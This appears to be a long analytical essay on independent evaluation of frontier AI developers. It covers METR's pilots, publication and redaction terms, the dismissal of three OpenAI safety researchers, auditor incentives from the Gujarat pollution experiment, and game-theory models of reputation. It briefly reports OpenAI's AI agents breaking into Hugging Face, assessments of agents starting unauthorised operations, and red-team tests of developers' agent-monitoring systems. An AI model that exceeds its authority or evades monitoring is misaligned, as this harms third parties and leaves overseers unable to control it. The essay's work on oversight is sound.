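METR has described these pressures on its own work in several documents. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and took its present name in December 2023. By then it had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked with Anthropic on Claude, which led some people to think of it as an auditor. METR later said that nobody should describe this work as an audit of either model, and called the projects informal pilots or research collaborations. The work was under an NDA, and METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. OpenAI hadn't let it fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) or test the version that went on sale.

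METR's access has grown a great deal since then. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, describes a three-week exercise in early 2026 in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. The terms of publication have improved less steadily.

| Published work | What the developer controlled | What METR could tell readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | All disclosure outside the company | Nothing |
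| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Non-public information, but not the text as a whole | Whether they mattered to its conclusions |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval of the text | That OpenAI had a right of approval |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Non-public information, except the outline of the terms | Whether they mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, October 2026 | Sensitive information in a public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |

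METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which no company could veto.

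METR also says that its need for strong working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and its judgement during it. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it didn't tell readers where some interesting supporting details had been lost. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stands by its claims and conclusions.

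An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but readers can't check whether METR was equally strict with claims that flattered the companies. The omissions do fit the rule above, since METR gave up minor points and kept its unfavourable conclusion that the four companies' agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not very robust ones. Avoiding comparisons also fits, because a company that looks worse than its rivals has more reason to withdraw than one of four that share the same criticism. But a comparison would have been especially useful to customers and governments.

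The silent exit could bias the public report as a whole. Suppose half the companies that start such an exercise have a serious problem, and half of those leave after seeing their private report. Only a third of the companies in the public report would then have a serious problem. But without the option to leave, some companies might never have started, and METR would have learned nothing about them. METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

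In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate. Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour but not earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish only 30 of them, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

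METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report after hearing from OpenAI. It worried that if the report made OpenAI regret the invitation, other developers might decide not to bring in outsiders after a serious incident. METR disclosed that this worry had affected its choices in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it again stood by its substantive claims.

METR's future investigations would benefit the public as well as METR, so even an evaluator that cared only about the public might leave something out to protect its access. If publishing a finding is worth 2 to the public but adds a 10% risk of losing future access worth 30, the expected loss is 3, and holding back looks reasonable. But future access is worth 30 only if the evaluator tells the public what it finds. If it will soften every later report to protect its access, that access might be worth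 only 15. The expected loss from publishing is then 1.5, so it should publish now.

Criticizing OpenAI privately seems to have helped METR. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but spent six there over three visits. They returned after questioning in their first private report how OpenAI had built the datasets, and again after pointing out in their second that the data were incomplete. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the final visit. The public couldn't yet see these complaints, so OpenAI's response to them is weaker evidence that it is willing to respond to criticism than a response to public complaints would be.

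The October publication gave the public less detail than OpenAI received. That summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. According to CNA, they had access to internal code and documentation, though OpenAI staff accompanied them and their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The evaluators expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they hadn't intended the pilot to give the public a full picture.

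OpenAI's engineers may have found 61 pages from people who had read the code far more useful than another public evaluation. Readers of the summary had to take the fixes on trust, and couldn't learn from METR whether OpenAI had removed anything important. The exercise ended on 11 August, four days before METR began its last visit for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR's report on the hack came out on 26 August. The weaker terms therefore don't show that OpenAI was punishing METR for that report.

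METR doesn't take payment from developers for such assessments, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation. It can afford to refuse payment. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The free access was worth less than 1% of the new commitments. Refusing payment makes METR less dependent on developers, but it still needs them for access to their internal records, which no donor can provide.

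METR doesn't seem to have lost much access so far by publishing unwelcome reports. After the Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI let it evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic let it test Claude Opus 5.5 before release. This is encouraging, though METR had already decided how critical each report would be, and developers might have responded differently to a harsher one. The record is also short. Even if an evaluator published ten unwelcome reports and never lost access, the risk of losing it after each report could still be as high as 26%. It would take 44 such reports in a row to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below the 6.7% in the example.

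### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator working inside a company also depends on employees who answer its questions and argue for giving it access. An Anthropic employee initiated METR's work on the company's monitoring systems. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was the main technical contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about a month after METR published its findings.

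On 1 October OpenAI said that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The company didn't identify the information.

The three replied a week later in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the working norms of the time and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of a leak to the press,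 and said that Wang had notified an executive after opening a sensitive email by accident. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

According to Korbak, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him in person that it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment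 to safety* (2026).

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it preferred to keep individual employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

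Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An employer may have good legal and personal reasons not to describe a real breach, but an employer using an alleged breach as a pretext would also keep quiet. The employees know what they sent to evaluators, but say they don't know exactly what OpenAI objected to.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious whichever account is true. An employee faces a choice like the evaluator's, but risks losing a job instead of access. Suppose an engineer values her job 50 times as much as answering an evaluator's question fully. She would answer if she saw a 1% risk of dismissal, but not if she saw a 3% risk. Balesni told his followers that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to outside groups. His account is secondhand, and he is a party to the dispute.

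Clear rules would help both OpenAI and outside evaluators. If OpenAI specified which information its staff may share, with whom and after whose approval, an engineer would know which conversations were safe, and anyone tempted to pass on a trade secret would know the consequences. If the rules are vague, careful employees have to avoid even harmless conversations, and an evaluator could lose much of its information while its formal access stayed the same.

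Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI told CNBC that its coming work with evaluators would build on its collaboration with METR and Redwood. The review of its monitoring appeared on 22 October, but the researchers had finished their work on it in August, so its publication doesn't show whether OpenAI would offer METR the same access again. Developers and evaluators were still negotiating future terms that autumn.

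### What developers risk

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, according to Reuters. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second precaution would reduce leaks but make the evaluator more dependent on one company. If that company stopped working with it, the evaluator would have no projects left, whereas one with projects at three companies could survive losing one. It would also be harder for the evaluator to notice that two companies shared a flaw. If the restriction applied only to individual staff, a larger organisation could avoid some of these problems by sending different people to different companies.

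Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A break-in at an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets could do much more harm.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Companies therefore can't always protect their secrets by withholding only irrelevant details. In the Hugging Face report, for example, the agents' reasoning was central evidence about why they had acted as they did, so readers had a good reason to want more of it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to limit how much of that reasoning rivals could read.

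Legal liability gives developers another reason for caution, because a detailed outside report, like a tester's email about a jailbreak, could become evidence against them. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised access connected to its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), though it said that a notice didn't always mean anyone had seen confidential information. The Straits Times also mentions a broad investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. It is unclear how much the risk of liability has influenced redactions. METR repeatedly gives intellectual property as the reason for OpenAI's cuts to the Hugging Face report.

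The reputational stakes are also unusually high, because Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. An unfavourable report could put off investors, but a favourable one from a credible evaluator could reassure them. This gives developers a reason to give evaluators access.

A developer can weigh these risks much as the evaluator does. Suppose an outside review brings it 5 units of benefit through better safeguards and greater credibility. A 2% chance of a leak that would do 100 units of harm is an expected loss of 2. A 50% chance of an unwelcome finding that would do 4 units of harm if published adds another 2, so the review is still worth having. But if more candid publication raised the harm from an unwelcome finding to 8, the total expected loss would be 6, and the developer would keep the evaluators out. METR feared this outcome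 when it edited the Hugging Face report.

Keeping evaluators out also hurts a developer, and hurts it more when other developers let them in. If refusing would lower the developer's payoff by 2 because customers and governments lose confidence in it, the developer does better to accept even the more candid review. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised to admit embedded evaluators, so refusing would now be more embarrassing for either company. This most benefits a well-known evaluator such as METR, because people would notice if a developer dropped it. A small firm on its first contract has less protection, since a developer can decline to renew without outsiders asking why.

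## Contract and audit terms that make honest reporting pay

An evaluator's fear of losing its next contract comes from the terms of its current one. The developer usually chose the evaluator, can decide not to renew, and has some control over what the public reads. Different terms might make an honest report much less risky for the evaluator. The best field evidence for this comes from factories in India.

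### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement for two years and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

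The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others each got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians then did "back-checks", repeating a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors on the new terms were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. The change in how auditors worked also reduced pollution at their plants, even though the limits were no stricter. The average fall was 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants.

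Because the experiment changed several terms together, it can't show how much each one mattered. But each affects the evaluator's choice in a clear way. As before, an evaluator publishes an unwelcome finding if the value of doing so, *b*, exceeds the expected loss of future work, *qV*. Random assignment brings the risk *q* close to zero, because the next job doesn't depend on this report. Central payment takes the fee out of *V*. Back-checks make it costly to stay silent. If a second test takes place with probability *r*, and the evaluator loses *K* when the test exposes an omission, publishing is worthwhile if

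*b* + *rK* > *qV*.

The evaluator in the earlier example stayed silent because *b* was 2 and *qV* was 3. If one report in five gets a second test and the evaluator loses 8 when an omission is exposed, the left side rises to 2 + 8/5 = 3.6. This is more than 3, so the evaluator publishes.

This may not work as well for AI. A technician can hold a second probe in the same chimney and compare the two numbers. But a second evaluator who looks for deceptive behaviour in a model may use different prompts and reach a different answer, even if both evaluators are honest. If a second test exposed only half of all omissions, the left side would fall to 2.8 and the evaluator in the example would again stay silent.

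Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can do each other's work. Few organisations can evaluate an advanced model from the inside, and they have different specialities, so a lottery might send biologists to inspect a system for monitoring software agents. The Gujarat auditors needed little from a plant beyond access to its chimneys, whereas an embedded evaluator depends on engineers to explain their code. A developer could comply with an evaluator it didn't choose but give it very little help.

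### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

In all the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026, the developer chose the evaluator, which allows it to look for a lenient one. If three evaluators each have a 30% chance of taking a lenient view of a model, a developer that can consult all three has a 66% chance of finding at least one who does.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Their proposals would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and set a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from better terms. But auditors would also have to reveal their income and pass up some jobs.

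They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A central fund would help less than it did in Gujarat, because an AI evaluator depends on a developer for more than money. If fees make up 5 of the 30 points of future value and access makes up the other 25, paying the fees from a central fund lowers the expected loss from publishing only from 3 points to 2.5, and the evaluator still stays silent.

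Some evaluators already refuse fees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. However, OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a researcher known for harsh reports.

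Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, has closer business ties to the company. Faculty is the specialist AI business of Accenture, a consulting firm that helps companies and governments use AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

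A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence as one of the things evaluators need, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture could meet that condition and still have a lot to lose if it fell out with Anthropic. An evaluator of Accenture's size is harder to intimidate than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, because one contract matters less to it. But Accenture sells AI projects, so its commercial interests align with Anthropic's.

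Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is also in an ambiguous position. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The blogger thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. Such work may be very useful for finding and fixing flaws, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

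### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

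Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

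These replies leave much of the report unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract defines nearly everything an evaluator learns on site as confidential, the developer can block publication of nearly all of it without needing a veto over the rest.

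Evaluators had already tried to set terms together in a public letter in September. It listed minimum conditions for their work, including independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. An evaluator that turns down a bad contract on its own may lose the work to a competitor. If every evaluator made the same demands, the developer would have no one else to hire, but signing the letter doesn't stop anyone from accepting less later.

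Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, promising independent evaluation without specifying how it should work.

### The terms each evaluator got

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company is developing three tiers, with more access and more freedom to publish at the higher ones. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

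| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Systems roughly as open as they are to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second tier |
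| Anthropic and Faculty | Model tests, safeguards and alignment | Still under discussion in October |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Code, data, training results and intermediate models, within an agreed scope, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second review still under discussion | May publish findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
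| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations, for six weeks | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can redact; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Some findings public, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the strongest terms in the table. Its six researchers at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. But Anthropic can't veto what they write about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. That encouragement matters after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, because employees have less to fear from answering frankly when they know their employer wants them to talk.

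Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its appointment, because Anthropic invited METR and could stop inviting it, while a bank can't dismiss an examiner who works for the government.

The three tiers are a formal version of reciprocity. An evaluator starts with little access and no freedom to publish, and Anthropic may move it to a higher tier later. A company has good reason to see how a new partner handles secrets before sharing more of them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

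An evaluator on the first tier has the most to gain from pleasing the developer. Suppose promotion is worth 40 to an evaluator and an unwelcome finding would cut its chance of promotion by ten percentage points. Reporting the finding then lowers its expected gain from promotion by 4, twice the value of publishing in the earlier example. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its promotion criteria in advance and limiting them to things like accuracy and security. An evaluator that met the criteria but wasn't promoted could then point this out.

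### What a visible redaction tells the reader

OpenAI's terms have become more open since its earlier work with METR. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for dangerous misuse. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had set guidelines for what was in scope, and METR needed its approval for the published text. By November 2026, OpenAI was asking for redactions instead, and evaluators could discuss how those redactions affected their conclusions.

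An invented example shows why the right to discuss redactions matters. Suppose a developer removed a serious finding from 10 out of 100 reports, and removed something important for a good reason, such as protecting a trade secret, from another 18. If evaluators can't mention redactions, readers can't tell the reports apart and should think each has a 10% chance of missing a serious finding. If evaluators flag every important redaction, 28 reports are flagged, and 10 of those (36%) are missing a serious finding. Readers can then tell that nothing important was removed from the other 72.

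Narrower grounds for redaction make the flag more informative. If the developer could cut important material for a good reason in only 5 reports instead of 18, two-thirds of the flagged reports would be ones where a serious finding had been hidden. Developers would then gain less by hiding a serious finding, since readers would suspect it anyway, as in the unravelling argument. The public can also see from the flag that there is a result to ask about.

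*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends almost exactly this combination. Evaluators would keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first but could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would then state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. Because the schedule is fixed, readers could also tell when a report was late.

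METR has also used its access to examine a developer's redactions. Its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 covered both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version, so readers could learn about the missing passages from someone who had read them.

Apollo can publish its own conclusions from its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind those conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because evidence of risk often overlaps with trade secrets, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the pilot.

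Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that his team had ignored a warning from a monitoring system, Apollo would have to find the warning in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

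There are fair reasons for the rule, since engineers can be wrong about other people's work and may speak more freely if a stray remark won't appear in a public report. But logs don't record some facts, such as a manager discouraging a test, and OpenAI decides whether the public hears about those. A refusal to attest is also hard to interpret, because the story might be false, impossible to confirm, or true and embarrassing. OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If the list is short, OpenAI might easily guess who told Apollo the story.

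Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish any results about such models. It can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This still leaves a large gap in what the public knows, because the models that have caused the most worrying incidents inside AI companies were often unreleased.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

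In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Transluce wrote that the access in its own pilot was "not comparable" to that. An evaluator has no obvious reason to play down its own access in public, so its statement is better evidence than most outside criticism.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and dictates different terms to each. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. But part of its case rests on a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but got one large training run, within which it can set its own priorities.

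Thezvi thinks an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and he says none of the four assessments covers this. He still welcomes them as useful work by credible organisations. The assessors also have no access to Slack, where employees talk informally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says unrestricted conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

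Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* brought OpenAI's reply to a wider audience by retelling an NPR report. A spokesperson said that embedded evaluation has no established industry standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. A pilot is a sensible way to start, and OpenAI had no legal duty to go this far. But Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, and Anthropic gave METR access much closer to that a month earlier.

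The disagreement sharpened in December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI wasn't giving his team the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions during the talks.

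Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo is missing. Nightingale considers the access insufficient and predicts that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. That report would at least be honest, but a hurried reader could mistake "found no evidence of subversion" for a clean result.

Meinke criticized OpenAI while his team still depended on it for access. By the reasoning in the condition above, he must have thought that the risk of losing access was small or that access on these terms wasn't worth much. His complaint was also useful in the negotiations, because OpenAI had publicly promised more than Apollo said it was getting. Transluce's agreement would make this kind of dispute easier to judge, because Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined, along with how this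 affected its conclusions.

### Who hears an unresolved concern

If a developer ignores a serious finding, an evaluator with no other options must either drop the matter or end the engagement. A threat to end the engagement is hard to believe, like the threat of permanent punishment in the repeated game. The evaluator loses less by complaining to the board, so the developer has more reason to expect a complaint.

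Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee gets the unredacted report, so it can see what OpenAI removed.

Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. The developer would publish which recommendations it would adopt and its progress on them. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators would take the worst cases to a government body if everything else had failed. The developer would also have to give evaluators any information they asked for or give a specific reason for refusing.

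A board is still part of the company. Its members may take a longer view than the executives, but they also want the company to do well, and they can resolve a concern without telling anyone outside. A government can act for people who have no seat on the board, but employees may talk less to evaluators who have a duty to report to it. The proposal to go to the government only after other steps have failed is meant to limit both problems.

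Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks in either proposal, since an evaluator that hid a finding would risk losing all its work rather than one client.

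They also define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit relies on the company's own claims. The best current practice reaches the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The technology and organisation needed for the top two levels don't exist yet, and until they do, even an evaluator with excellent contract terms has to trust the developer to some extent.

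### What the law requires

Two sets of rules already require some developers to use outside testers. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signing is voluntary, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code exempts a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, and a company that searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

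Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. This part of the law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, doesn't require developers to use third parties for those assessments. A separate clause requires each developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law. Such an audit can establish that a developer has broken the rules, but a developer could follow all of them and still have a dangerous model.

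A law can require audits and still let the audited company pick its auditor. The plants in Gujarat also had to submit audits, and under the old system those audits contained thousands of readings just below the limit. Auditors became more honest only when the plants could no longer choose and pay them. Under the Illinois clause, the developer retains its own auditor, much as the plants did.

A legal duty to have an evaluator supports reciprocity only if the developer can't easily replace one it dislikes. In the invented payoff table, the developer got 4 after a breakdown and needed a continuation weight of 0.67 to stay honest. If a law penalised any developer without an evaluator, so that a breakdown left it with only 2, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and honest dealing would be easier to sustain. But if the developer could satisfy the law by hiring a more lenient evaluator, it would lose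 little from a breakdown and the threshold would rise instead.

Even a well-designed legal duty would leave much dependent on the relationship between the company and its evaluators. A law can require a company to open its records and answer questions, and punish it for lying, but it can't easily require an engineer to mention a problem nobody has thought to ask about, or an evaluator to tell the company early about a flaw outside the audit's scope. Both will volunteer such information more readily if the other side has responded well to it before.

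## Coordinators and shared records of conduct

A reputation for treating testers badly hurts a developer only if later testers hear about it. Outside AI testing, game theorists have worked out several ways to enforce honest behavior among people who barely know each other. These differ mainly in how much people need to know about each other's past.

### How strangers can keep each other honest

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) models a community whose members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma and can't recognise each other. Each member cooperates until someone cheats her, and from then on she cheats everyone she meets. Cheating therefore spreads until it harms the person who started it. Kandori showed that fear of this can keep a community honest under some conditions, even though each member knows only what has happened to her.

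This system would be harsh on testers and developers. After A belittles her, Ines would publish her next finding about company B at once, and B, which had done nothing wrong, would treat its next tester badly. Even one honest mistake can eventually ruin cooperation for everyone. The system is also slow, because the number of cheats can at most double each round. Cheating therefore needs at least four rounds to reach everyone in a community of 16, and ten in a community of 1,024.

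In indirect reciprocity, people treat you according to how you treated others. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled it in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998). Each person has a score that rises when she helps someone and falls when she refuses, and people help those with good scores. If the helper loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing a stranger's score is greater than *c*/*b*. Suppose a tester loses 2 points by waiting for a fix and gains 5 from fair treatment by the next developer. Cooperation can then last only if developers know a tester's record more than 40% of the time.

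A simple score is unfair to anyone who punishes a cheat. If company A stalls for a year and Ines then publishes, her score falls just as if she had betrayed a fair developer. The economist Robert Sugden described a better rule in 1986, under which refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't count against you. But to apply it, company B has to know that A stalled before Ines published.

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast model a system in which a judge keeps the records of traders' conduct. The model is inspired by the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe, and by the fairs of Champagne, where merchants often dealt with people they might not meet again. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other trader has an unpaid judgment against him. If a trader who consulted the judge is then cheated,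 he can complain, and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot collect the damages, but he records any refusal to pay, and other traders then stop dealing honestly with the trader who refused.

The invented developer in the payoff table shows why this helps. It gains 4 by belittling a tester, and loses 2 in every later round if nobody trusts it. When only the same tester could punish it, a patience of 0.9 and a 0.7 chance of meeting her again gave it a continuation weight of 0.63, too low to keep it honest. With a shared record, any later tester can punish it, and it is almost certain to hear from another one, so the weight rises to about 0.9. If consulting the judge reduces its payoff by 0.2 a round, its good name is worth 1.8 × 0.9/0.1, or 16.2. Damages between 4 and 16.2 will then keep it honest. If damages were smaller, the developer would still gain by cheating, and if they were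 larger, it would refuse to pay them.

| Model | What people must know | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Community enforcement | Only how others have treated them | Distrust spreads until it reaches the cheat |
| Indirect reciprocity | The other person's score, and ideally the reasons for it | Strangers refuse to help |
| Law merchant | Whether the other person has an unpaid judgment | Traders shun anyone who won't pay |

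Historians doubt that the Champagne fairs worked this way. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that public authorities enforced contracts there, so the fairs are poor evidence that a record can replace a court. The model still shows that a community needs little information if someone reliable keeps it. A tester doesn't have to study A's whole history if she can find out whether A has left an earlier complaint unresolved.

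### How CERT/CC handles a report

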